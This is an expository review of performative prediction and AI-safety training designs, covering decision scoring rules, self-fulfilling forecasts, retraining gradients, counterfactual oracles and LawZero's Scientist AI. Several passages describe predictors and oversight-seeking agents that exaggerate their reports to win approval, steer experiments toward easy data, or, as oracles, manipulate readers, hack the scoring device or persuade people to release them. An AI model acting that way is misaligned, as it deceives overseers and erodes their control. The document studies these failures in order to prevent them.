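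Hudson proves that averaging the reports also works for two predictors, but only if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a condition called independence, which means that mixing two forecasts with the same third forecast never reverses their ranking. A preference for uncertain experiments violates this condition, because forecasts of 0.95 and 0.05 are both fairly certain but their average, 0.5, is as uncertain as a forecast can be. The score also has to be the difference in accuracy itself, because a prize for the winner alone encourages forecasters to exaggerate. Witkowski and colleagues found this effect, and *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) lists it among related distortions.

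Joint scoring gives a predictor only a weak incentive to be honest about options that the decision maker doesn't take. A false report about such an option doesn't raise the predictor's score, but a modest one doesn't lower it either. Hudson shows that choosing partly at random can create a strict incentive to be honest about every option that has some chance of being chosen. Unlike the weighting scheme, this method can exclude options that would be disastrous.

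A more serious limitation is that the theorems assume every predictor has access to the true probabilities. If one predictor had better information than its rival about assay A, its expected score would be higher than its rival's if A were run and equal if B were run, so it would again have an incentive to steer the choice toward A. Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work. Two predictors trained on the same poor data could also make the same mistake while reporting honestly.

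### Scores without the noise, and scores for the decision

Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting the entropy from the loss to remove the noise from the score. An honest predictor's expected score would then be zero on every assay.

The laboratory doesn't know the entropy, but it can estimate it by running the chosen experiment several times. For the Brier score, let $f$ be the forecast and $\hat p$ the success rate over $n$ runs. The quantity

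$$(\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

then equals $(p-f)^2$ on average, where $p$ is the true probability. The method needs at least two runs of each chosen experiment but no selection probabilities. It removes the reward for the false report about B without adding a penalty. A predictor that keeps the laboratory on A expects zero, and so does one that honestly lets it run B.

A decision maker can also ask for a recommendation instead of forecasts. Chen and colleagues show that this can elicit the best option without any randomness, provided the payment rises with how well the choice turns out. But the decision maker must then decide beforehand how much each outcome is worth. For a laboratory, an experiment's value lies largely in what researchers learn from it, which is much harder to measure than whether an assay succeeded.

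Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, allow misreporting and correct for it. They study oversight of AI agents, where an agent reports how likely an action is to succeed. A scoring rule rewards accurate reports, but the same report also determines whether the agent gets permission to act. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the approval rule that is best for the overseer always gives the agent a reason to misreport. But the overseer can predict how far the agent will exaggerate.

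Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 60% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 points to the agent on the Brier scale. Exaggerating from $p$ to $r$ worsens the agent's expected score by $(r-p)^2$. If the overseer approves only actions with a reported chance of at least 80%, an agent whose action has a 60% chance would lose exactly 0.04 by exaggerating enough to get approval. Agents with a lower chance would lose more than approval is worth, and those with a higher chance would lose less, so the overseer approves the right actions even though many of the reports are false.

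This works because the agent incurs a penalty for every exaggeration. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* makes the same assumption and scores every report against a result. In the retraining loop, a false report that prevents an experiment incurs no penalty, so there is nothing from which to calculate a threshold.

### When the forecast changes the result

In all the examples so far, forecasts affect only which experiment runs, but they can also change the results. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues ask whether a proper score leads to accurate forecasts when this happens. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is self-fulfilling, meaning that it is accurate once people have reacted to it.

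One might expect a forecaster who maximises a proper score to choose a fixed point, but in general it doesn't. Let $f(r)$ be the true probability after the forecaster reports $r$. The expected log loss is $-f(r)\ln r-(1-f(r))\ln(1-r)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{r-f(r)}{r(1-r)}\;-\;f'(r)\,\ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The first term reflects accuracy and is zero at a fixed point. The second reflects the forecaster's influence and is zero only if $r=1/2$ or a small change in the report doesn't affect the result. At any other fixed point, a small move away from the truth lowers the expected loss. If a higher report leads to a higher result, the forecaster lowers its expected loss by moving its report closer to certainty.

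Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and it is accurate only if it is 10%, 60% or 90%. Given their formula for the readers' reaction, the report with the lowest expected log loss is about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely and has an expected loss of 0.252. A forecast of 10% would have been accurate and far better for the bank, but its expected loss is higher, at 0.325.

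They also measured the size of such errors in simulations with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score. Across 948 randomly generated worlds, the best-scoring report was on average 0.100 from the true distribution and 0.152 from the fixed point, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. The worlds are simple linear ones, so the figures only roughly indicate how large the errors might be elsewhere.

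Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a suitable rule can bring the forecaster's best report arbitrarily close to the truth. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this. Even with two outcomes, any such rule makes errors at some probabilities matter exponentially more than at others, so it would be hard to use in practice.

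Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% triggers the care and turns out far too high, and any other forecast turns out too low. With the best-scoring forecast, exactly 70%, these patients don't get the extra care and 90% of them die.

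The hospital could ask for two conditional forecasts instead, one with the care and one without. Each would then have a fixed correct answer, whatever the predictor reports, but the forecasts would still affect whether the hospital gives the care. The predictor gets its best expected score by reporting 90% without the care and more than 90% with it, so that the hospital withholds the care and never tests the false forecast. A laboratory that asks how likely each assay is to succeed if run is already using conditional forecasts, so it is exposed to the same problem.

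### The forecaster behind the theorems

These incentive results all assume that the forecaster chooses its reports to get the best expected score. To benefit from the false report about B, a predictor would have to account for how the selector uses its reports and pick the report that leads to the easier assay. A model can predict both assays perfectly without doing any of this. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own predictions when making them. Such a predictor would report 0.6 for B even under a score that rewards reporting 0.96.

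Hudson's experiments show what can happen when training does produce a score maximiser. In a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, neural networks predicted the outcome of each action, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions whose predicted outcomes it valued most. Without joint scoring, the networks became more accurate on the chosen actions than any other networks in the comparison. Their accuracy across all actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy kept rising both on the chosen actions and across all actions.

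These networks learned to misreport because Hudson trained them with a gradient that passed through the decision, so each update included how changing a prediction would change the decision maker's action. In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that already misreported and removed that part of the gradient. Misreporting declined, but one version of joint scoring reduced it faster and further.

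## Why per-example gradient descent leaves out the effect on future data

Developers normally train predictors without the part of the gradient that led Hudson's networks to misreport. On the second view of the retraining loop, this is why no update in ordinary training pushes the predictor to steer toward easy experiments, even though doing so would improve its score. A few lines of calculus show this, and also show what would restore the incentive to steer.

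### The two terms of the gradient

In per-example gradient descent, the training software calculates the predictor's average loss on a batch of stored results. It then works out how a small change in each parameter would alter that average, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation treats the stored results as constants, so it leaves out the fact that a different predictor would have led the laboratory to run different experiments.

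Let $\theta$ stand for the predictor's parameters and $z$ for one data point, meaning an experiment together with its result. Let $p_\theta(z)$ be the probability that the loop produces $z$ while the laboratory is using the predictor with parameters $\theta$. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, define the performative risk as the predictor's expected loss on the data that its own use brings about:

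$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]=\int \ell(z;\theta)\,p_\theta(z)\,dz .$$

The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. The product rule therefore gives two terms, and because $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta$, both are averages over the same data:

$$\nabla R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(z)\big].$$

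The first term is the ordinary loss gradient, which measures how the loss on given data changes as the predictions change. The second measures how the data change. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derive this split and point out that standard retraining by gradient descent estimates only the first term. Averaging the loss gradient over a batch is enough to estimate that term. Estimating the second requires information about how the distribution responds to the parameters, which a batch collected with a single predictor does not contain.

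### The missing term for assay B

In the example of the two assays, keep the predictor's report for A at its true value of 0.95 and let $q$ be its report for B, whose true success rate is 0.6. The selector now chooses at random. It runs B with a probability $s(q)$ that changes smoothly with the report, and otherwise runs A. The performative risk is

$$R(q)=s(q)\,L_B(q)+\big(1-s(q)\big)L_A ,$$

where $L_B(q)=-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$ is the expected log loss on B and $L_A=0.199$ is the expected log loss on A. Its derivative is

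$$R'(q)=s(q)\,\frac{q-0.6}{q(1-q)}+s'(q)\,\big[L_B(q)-L_A\big].$$

At the honest report, $q=0.6$, the ordinary gradient is zero, so per-example training does not change the report. The omitted term is $(0.673-0.199)\,s'(0.6)$, or 0.474 times the derivative of B's selection probability.

The sign of that derivative depends on the selector. If the selector tends to choose uncertain experiments, raising $q$ above 0.6 makes B look more certain and so less likely to be chosen, which means $s'(0.6)$ is negative. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a method that included the omitted term would raise the report. If the selector tends to choose experiments that are likely to succeed, $s'(0.6)$ is positive, and the same method would lower the report. In both cases the report moves in the direction that makes B less likely to be chosen, because each run of B adds 0.474 nats more loss than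 a run of A.

For example, suppose the selector runs each assay with a probability proportional to its predicted entropy. At the honest report of 0.6, it runs B 77% of the time, $s'(0.6)$ is −0.106 and the omitted term is −0.050. Descent on both terms would move the report from 0.6 to about 0.619 and stop there, lowering the expected loss by only about 0.0005 nats. A report of 0.999 would do much better, with an expected loss of 0.297 instead of 0.565, because the selector would then hardly ever run B. But to get there, the predictor would have to pass through reports like 0.95, where the expected loss is 0.714. So even with the omitted term restored, small steps from an honest start may produce only a slight distortion.

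The ordinary gradient is proportional to $s(q)$, so the selector affects how fast training corrects a wrong report on B, but not which report it corrects toward. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a general version for squared loss: however a deployed model changes how often each input appears in the data, the best prediction for each input stays the same. The proof assumes that every input keeps some chance of appearing and that the model can fit each input separately. In a small network that shares parameters between assays, more data on A could still worsen the fit on B.

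The requirement that every input keep some chance of appearing matters a lot in practice. Suppose the laboratory uses the earlier selector, which always runs the assay with the higher predicted entropy, and the predictor reports 0.96 for B because of some accident in its early training. The laboratory never runs B, so the predictor gets no gradient on B and the error stays, even though per-example training doesn't push the predictor toward the false report.

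### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues studied repeated retraining, in which developers fit each new model to data produced by the use of the previous one. A model is performatively *stable* if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use brings about, so retraining returns the same model. It is performatively *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own use brings about. At a stable point, the first term of the gradient is zero. At an optimal point, the two terms sum to zero if the risk is smooth and the point is not at the edge of the allowed range.

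In a version of their coin-flip example where the forecast affects the result itself, the coin lands heads with probability $0.6+0.2q$ when the predictor reports $q$. If the predictor starts at 0.5 and developers retrain it on plenty of data each time, its reports go 0.5, 0.7, 0.74, 0.748 and so on toward 0.75. A report of 0.75 is stable and matches the probability of heads, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. The optimal report is 0.833, which makes heads 76.7% likely and has an expected squared error of 0.1833. It is further from the probability of heads but has a lower expected error because it makes the coin more predictable.

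Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upward by at least some amount $\gamma$ everywhere, so a small change in the data can't move the best fit very far.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the parameters or the data.
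- The data respond only mildly to the model. If two models differ by some distance in their parameters, the data distributions they bring about differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance, and $\varepsilon$ is less than $\gamma/\beta$.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than 1. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining never converges in some cases. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result, with a stricter limit on $\varepsilon$, for developers who take a single gradient step per round instead of retraining fully.

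They also prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the data respond weakly enough to the model, but this guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the stable point has the *highest* performative risk. With numbers chosen for simplicity, the loss is $\theta^2/2-\theta z$ and the data point is always $z=0.75\,\theta$. The best parameter for a given $z$ is $\theta=z$, so each round of retraining shrinks the parameter by a quarter, toward zero. But the performative risk, which counts the model's influence on the data, is $-0.25\,\theta^2$. This is largest at zero, so each round of retraining increases it.

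Economists and engineers who want low performative risk regard this as a defect of retraining, but for someone worried about manipulation it is closer to a safety property, since the method ignores opportunities to benefit by changing the data. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, make this case for AI systems that answer questions. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating a gradient. They show that ordinary training on one observed outcome at a time amounts to applying a stop-gradient to the model's effect on the world, and that such training can settle only on self-fulfilling forecasts.

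In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the best-scoring forecast was about 97%, but a forecaster under per-example training would drift to the self-fulfilling forecast of 90% if its forecasts started above 60%, and to the one of 10% if they started below. The forecast of 60% is also self-fulfilling, but it is unstable because readers would overreact to a small error in either direction. So the training adds no exaggeration, but it doesn't favour the outcome in which the bank survives. Treutlein and Hudson accept this, and note that the self-fulfilling forecast a system reaches depends on where it starts and on the details of the training.

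### Strong influence and abrupt selectors

Many laboratories don't meet the conditions under which Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that retraining converges. When a selector runs whichever assay ranks highest, a tiny change in a prediction can replace one experiment with another. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 when the model's forecast is at least ½ and always 1 when it is lower. A model retrained on the latest outcome alone then alternates between forecasting 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists.

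*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem by allowing a random mixture of models. Its theorem covers any training algorithm with "no regret", meaning that over many rounds the algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best single model on the same data. If the laboratory uses a randomly chosen past model each time, the mixture is approximately stable, however abruptly the data respond. In the alternating example, the forecasts settle near ½ if the model is retrained on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one. Finding a single stable model, by contrast, can be computationally intractable when the data respond strongly.

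Regret, like the ordinary gradient, leaves out a model's effect on future data. It compares models only on the data that arrived, not on the data a different model would have produced. Gradient descent has no regret when the loss is convex in the parameters, and the gap from stability then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The loss of a deep neural network isn't convex, so the theorem offers no guarantee for large predictors, though it is still a guide to what to expect.

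Hardt considers models that strongly influence the results, and assumes that each outcome is a mixture of the model's own prediction and a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose clicks on a website depend 90% on how prominently a model displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 22 rounds only about a tenth is left, and the predictions approach the item's quality. If the influence is even stronger, developers have to add a penalty on large predictions, and then only the relative sizes of the predictions are right. When predictions affect only the choice of experiment, as with the two assays, they have no effect on the outcome itself, and one round with enough data on every assay gives the correct forecasts.

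Most laboratories retrain on all the data they have collected, not just the latest round. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that using older data can help retraining converge when the data respond more strongly to the model. Its proof gives the best guarantee for retraining on the last two rounds. With more than five rounds, the guarantee is weaker than for the latest round alone.

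All of these results concern where retraining ends up, and in none of them does the training itself favour data that are easier to predict. They assume that developers use only the first term of the gradient. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, separates methods for finding a stable point, such as retraining, from methods for finding an optimal one, such as the performative gradient descent that Izzo and colleagues invented. Methods of the second kind deliberately restore the missing term.

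### Training methods that include the missing term

Reinforcement learning can include the effect on future data without any knowledge of the selector. In a policy-gradient method, the model chooses its output $a$ at random from a distribution $\pi_\theta$, the loop runs, and the software records the loss $L$ that followed. The update estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big],$$

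and everything the output caused is already in $L$. Suppose the predictor reports either 0.6 or 0.96 for B, with equal probability, to the selector that always runs the assay with the higher predicted entropy. The loss averages 0.673 after the honest report and 0.199 after the false one, so the updates make the false report more common. The selector's abruptness is no obstacle, and neither is the range of bad reports between 0.6 and 0.96, because the method compares the two reports directly. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a model trained to estimate the eventual score of each possible prediction would lead to the same place if the system then chose the prediction with the best estimate.

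Reinforcement learning has this effect only if the recorded loss depends on which experiments the output led to. If developers reward a model for its answers to a fixed list of questions with known results, its answers can't change the list, so there is no effect on future data to learn about.

Hudson differentiated through the selector. This requires a selector that responds smoothly to the predictions and a formula for that response, so that the software can calculate how changing a report changes the chance of each experiment. If the predictions also change the results, the software needs a formula for that too. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) compares two ways of estimating the missing term in such cases. One differentiates through the shift in the data. The other weights each loss by the gradient of a log probability, as in a policy gradient, and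 becomes less reliable when the model's influence is strong.

Developers who don't know how the data respond can try to measure the response. The algorithm of Izzo and colleagues compares the data from successive models and estimates how the distribution moved as the parameters moved. It needs records from at least as many past models as there are parameters, which is feasible for a model with five parameters but not for a network with a billion, unless there is some shortcut. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also estimates the unknown response during training, using the known form of the loss and of the data distribution. A laboratory would have to add a procedure like this to its training code deliberately.

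Meta-learning is easier to overlook. An outer training process adjusts the learning procedure, for example the network's starting weights or its learning rate, to reduce the total loss over several rounds of predicting, experimenting and retraining. In unrolled meta-learning, the software differentiates through the whole sequence of rounds. If the sequence includes the selector, the outer gradient contains the effect of early predictions on later data. If the software instead replays stored data in every round, the gradient omits this effect, even though the calculation still spans many rounds. Treutlein and Hudson say that a search over learning algorithms that scores each by its accumulated loss would favour algorithms that exploit their influence. Population-based training, which copies the better-scoring models in a group, raises a similar concern.

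Faster retraining does not add the second term to the update, although Kulveit and colleagues expected a tight enough loop to produce steering. Farina and Perdomo's result for gradient descent covers even a model that updates and redeploys after every data point. Larger batches and averages over past losses leave the term out too. If a tight loop does produce steering, something other than the direction of the updates has to explain it, such as the "self-identification" between successive models that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

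### Credit assignment and the objections to it

AI safety researchers often make the same argument without calculus, in terms of credit assignment, which is how a training method determines what to change in a model after a good or bad result. A language model in training guesses the next word of a text that someone may have written years earlier. The word is fixed before the model guesses, so no guess can alter it, and training can't reward an attempt to. A laboratory's stored results are also fixed by the time the software calculates an update. If the predictor moves its report for B toward 0.96, its loss on the stored results for B goes up, and the update pushes the report back down. The update gives the report no credit for easier data it might lead to next month.

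Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a gradient, differentiates only the operations written in the program. If certain parameter values corrupted the computer's memory so that it recorded a falsely low loss, backpropagation would still follow the gradient of the loss as the program defines it, so it would be no more likely to keep those values than to lose them. Trial and error, which runs the system with slightly different parameters and keeps whatever records the lowest loss, would preserve the fault and favor changes that lowered the recorded loss further. Like the memory fault, a selector outside the training program has effects that backpropagation does not differentiate. Trial and error would respond to the selector's effects if each trial included a new choice of experiments, but not if each trial reused the stored results.

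If people act on a forecast and later train the model on what happened, the forecast may have helped cause the outcome. The update still treats the outcome as a constant, so it moves the forecast toward whatever happened and gives no extra credit for having caused it. Training can end at a self-fulfilling forecast, but only because the corrections stop there. The two-term gradient therefore supports a narrower conclusion than that of some participants in these debates, who say such training rewards self-fulfilling prophecies.

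The distinction may not be very reassuring in practice. If a scientist often asks a predictor what she will do next and tends to follow its answer, her behaviour becomes a little more regular. The predictor learns the regularity, and its next answers reinforce it. The data get steadily more predictable, even though no update rewarded the predictor for making them so.

Another objection is that a predictor might take account of its influence without any reward for doing so. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, a post he labels as brainstorming, Steven Byrnes considers a system that is trained only to fill in hidden parts of a data file and that people then use interactively. He argues that if the system includes these interactions in its model of the world, it can start to give manipulative answers instead of pure predictions.

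A reasoning error could lead a predictor to choose its outputs partly by their effects. Suppose it infers that announcing X would lead to Y, to which it had assigned a low probability. The correct response is to raise its probability for Y. But people often reason backwards and decide that X must be unlikely because Y is implausible. A predictor that made this mistake would lower its probability for X because of what announcing X would cause, and would tend to favour outputs that lead to unsurprising data.

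This mistake makes predictions less accurate, so it seems that gradient descent should reduce it wherever it shows up in training. But if all the training answers are fixed, training includes no cases in which the predictor's output changes what comes next. Whether the predictor still makes the mistake in those cases depends on how its training generalises to them.

Critics make the same point about goals. The credit-assignment argument describes only what the updates reward, so a network could still acquire a goal about its future data if a network with that goal happened to fit the past results equally well.

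## Training designs that keep a predictor's outputs out of its own feedback

Per-example training ignores a prediction's effect on later data, but only because of how the software calculates its updates. Developers can unintentionally make training depend on that effect by adding a stage of reinforcement learning or by choosing among models by their error in use. Some AI safety researchers therefore want a design rule that the consequences of a predictor's outputs can never feed back to it as a reward. The counterfactual oracle design scores only answers that nobody reads, and the Scientist AI design fixes the training data before each run.

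### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is a system whose only action is to answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it from their control. In their counterfactual oracle, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the real result and scores the hidden answer. If no erasure happens, the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.

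Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer and $S$ a proper scoring rule. The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure $E$ happens and 0 otherwise. The best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer earns nothing, because it can only influence people in the episodes that don't count. This holds even for a forecaster that picks whichever report scores best, like the one in the decision-market theorems, so it is a stronger protection than per-example training. But it requires that the oracle can't tamper with the automated scoring and that it maximises only the current episode's reward.

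Armstrong later simulated a simpler version. A forecaster outputs a number $x$ between −5 and 5, and the result is random, with an average that depends on $x$. The forecasts −2 and 4 are self-fulfilling on average. Forecasts in a tiny region around 2.5 represent cheating, such as hacking the measurement, and get a perfect score. For the counterfactual forecaster, each turn has a one in ten chance of an erasure, which replaces the published forecast with 0 and makes the average result 1.

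| How the forecaster learns | Where it settles | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all past results | 4 in 69% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Tries 11 whole numbers, keeps the best | −2 or −3 | 1 |
| Tries 101 values, keeps the best | 2.5 (the cheat) | 0 |
| Averages results from erased turns only | 1 | 1 if erased, 2 if published |

The forecaster that averages all past results behaves much like a predictor under per-example training. It never finds the cheat, but it ends up either at a very inaccurate self-fulfilling forecast or stuck at the lower limit. Searching over 101 values finds the cheat. The counterfactual forecaster gains nothing from the cheat, and its forecast of 1 is right whenever nobody sees the forecast. When people see it, the average result rises to 2.

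The same gap appeared when Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the network's forecast is public, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would be self-fulfilling. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero on those episodes but not on published forecasts.

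Users sometimes want a prediction to affect the outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope for forecasts they can then prove wrong by acting on them.

### What erasure would cost a laboratory

In a retraining loop, an erasure would hide the predictions from the selector for one round, and the laboratory would choose the experiment another way, such as by tossing a coin between assays A and B. If only those rounds count, a predictor that honestly reports success rates of 0.95 for A and 0.6 for B has an expected loss of 0.436 nats. If it falsely reports 0.96 for B, its expected loss rises to 0.755 nats. The false report no longer lowers the predictor's loss, because it doesn't affect how often the laboratory runs B in those rounds.

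The predictor's incentives depend on how the laboratory chooses an assay in erased rounds. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking whether a medical treatment will work gives a useful answer only if people test the treatment after an erasure. If the laboratory always chose assay A in these rounds, it would never check the report on B, so training would not reward the predictor for getting that report right.

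They also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then be forecasting a world influenced by the second's answer. A laboratory would make this mistake if it used last month's model whenever the current model's output was erased, because an earlier version of the predictor would then be choosing the data. In a discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a commenter imagines several groups that each build an oracle for the stock market. Unless the groups coordinate their erasures, each oracle learns from prices that the others' published forecasts have moved.

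The main drawback of erasure is that it leaves little data to train on. If a laboratory erased one round in ten, a campaign that added 250 results, like those of Surana and colleagues, would have about 25 to train on. The selector would have picked the other 225 for their value, so training on them would let earlier predictions shape the data again. The weighting scheme of Chen and colleagues also needs some randomness, but it can use the result of every round. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. Nobody then has to hide a real answer, but the quality of the answers is limited by how accurately the model represents what happens when nobody reads them.

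The post with the stock-market discussion describes the design as a form of ordinary supervised learning, in which developers pick a random subset of cases for training after the model has answered. If the model can't tell which cases they will pick, it has no basis for behaving differently in training and in use. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* similarly explains that the system learns only in training episodes and people read its answers only in use episodes.

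Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that a physical device computes the loss, so an oracle seeking a low loss could still hack that device. Others replied that gradient descent doesn't reward such hacking, and that the worry is about what goals a model might acquire in training. Erasure removes a reward for manipulation, but it doesn't determine which goals the model acquires.

### A fixed dataset and an honest target

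Bengio and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. Instead of containing an oracle that may already have goals, they want to train a predictor that is very unlikely to develop any. Their predictor $Q$ takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and outputs a probability $Q(y\mid x)$. Before a training run starts, developers fix a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ observations. The target is the Bayesian posterior,

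$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,\,D_n),$$

which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting from broad prior beliefs $P_0$ and updating on the dataset. The training objective reaches zero only when $Q$ matches this posterior on every query. The dataset also keeps verified facts, such as measurements, apart from records that someone made a claim. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the persuasion and self-interest in human writing.

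The central rule, called consequence-invariant training, is that no signal in the objective, the updates or the choice of checkpoint may favour or penalise a predictor for what its deployed answers cause, or for what anyone expects or wants them to cause. LawZero, which is developing the design, illustrates the danger in *The Case for Scientist AI* with a footballer who plays for Brazil and also forecasts the World Cup. He could make his forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add in *The Scientist AI* that the rule excludes any objective based on anticipated future performance.

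Developers can easily break the rule by accident when they choose between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Suppose one checkpoint reports both assays accurately and another falsely reports 0.96 for B. If developers try each for a month with a selector that always runs the assay with the higher predicted entropy, the inaccurate checkpoint will have the lower loss, so they will probably keep it. If they score both on a fixed set with equal numbers of A and B, the accurate checkpoint has the lower loss, at 0.436 nats against 0.755. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow checkpoint selection only on metrics derived from the fixed dataset.

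The rule doesn't stop the predictor from forecasting the effects of its own answers. The design treats a deployed prediction as an intervention, meaning an outside change to the world, and the predictor learns to answer questions of the form "what is the probability of $y$ if the system announces $q$?" In the case of the technician who gets careless after seeing 0.95 next to assay A, the right answer for an announcement of 0.95 is 0.9. Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for a number that remains correct once it is public:

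$$q = Q\big(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big).$$

Here $\tilde Q$ is the prediction the system actually releases, and "do" marks the intervention.

More than one forecast may be self-fulfilling. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if given, a scaffold could openly choose 10% because it is the safest for the bank. Bengio and colleagues accept such a choice as long as its criteria are explicit and audited. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest ignoring consequences when choosing, for example by picking the answer that commits to least about the future. Here that would presumably mean 60%, which is much worse for the bank than 10%.

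When no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release the one that comes closest. In Hudson's hospital, however, where only a forecast above 70% triggers the extra care, the closest forecast is exactly 70%, which is off by 20 points and leaves the patients without the care. The design's guardrail withholds a forecast if releasing it looks too harmful compared with releasing none. That may not help here, because patients with no forecast might not get the care either. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes withholding a forecast is the cautious option.

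To keep forecasts about the future from distorting beliefs about the past, the objective can have two parts:

$$J(Q)=J_{\text{past}}\big(Q_{\text{past}};D_n\big)+J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big).$$

The first part fits explanations to the dataset. The second trains forecasts that follow from those explanations, while a stop-gradient (sg) holds the explanations fixed. Without the stop-gradient, training could lower the forecast loss by shifting the explanations toward whatever view of the world made the future easier to forecast.

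It is less clear how the predictor would learn what its announcements cause. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small cases in which a prediction affects the result and adding them to the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

### The symmetry test and the random walk

The rule so far is about what the training code contains. Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Let $\sigma$ be an invertible relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities. Reversing the outcomes of future fair coin flips is a simple case. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

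$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid \sigma x).$$

An objective is consequence-invariant if it gives $Q$ and its relabelled version the same score. The idea is that an objective that rewards some future outcomes over others would have to score one of two otherwise equivalent outcomes higher, so swapping them would change its score.

The Bayesian posterior is invariant under relabelling because it depends only on the dataset and the prior probabilities, and relabelling changes neither. A partly trained network usually is not invariant, because its errors are asymmetric, so the paper requires invariance only of the objective and the training process.

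Their main example is a random walk in which a point starts at 0 on the number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step right equals the predictor's published forecast, limited to the range from 1/4 to 3/4. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone can't stop the predictor from steering the point. For instance, it could drive the point toward +10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the point is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above, and still pass a calibration check.

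The symmetry rules this out. Swapping left and right preserves the prior, so an invariant predictor has to treat mirror-image positions in mirror-image ways. Write $b(z)=Q(\text{right}\mid z)-\tfrac12$ for its lean to the right at position $z$. Then

$$b(-z)=-b(z).$$

The predictor that steers toward +10 leans right by 1/4 at position 5. To pass the test, it would have to lean left by 1/4 at position −5, but it leans right there too, so it fails.

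Bengio and colleagues concede two limits. A predictor that always pushes the point back toward 0 still counts as invariant, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection is also limited by the set of symmetries the predictor's query language can express, which the paper doesn't analyse. In a second example, the positions form a circle and a random offset is added to the starting point after deployment, so an invariant predictor can't steer toward any particular position.

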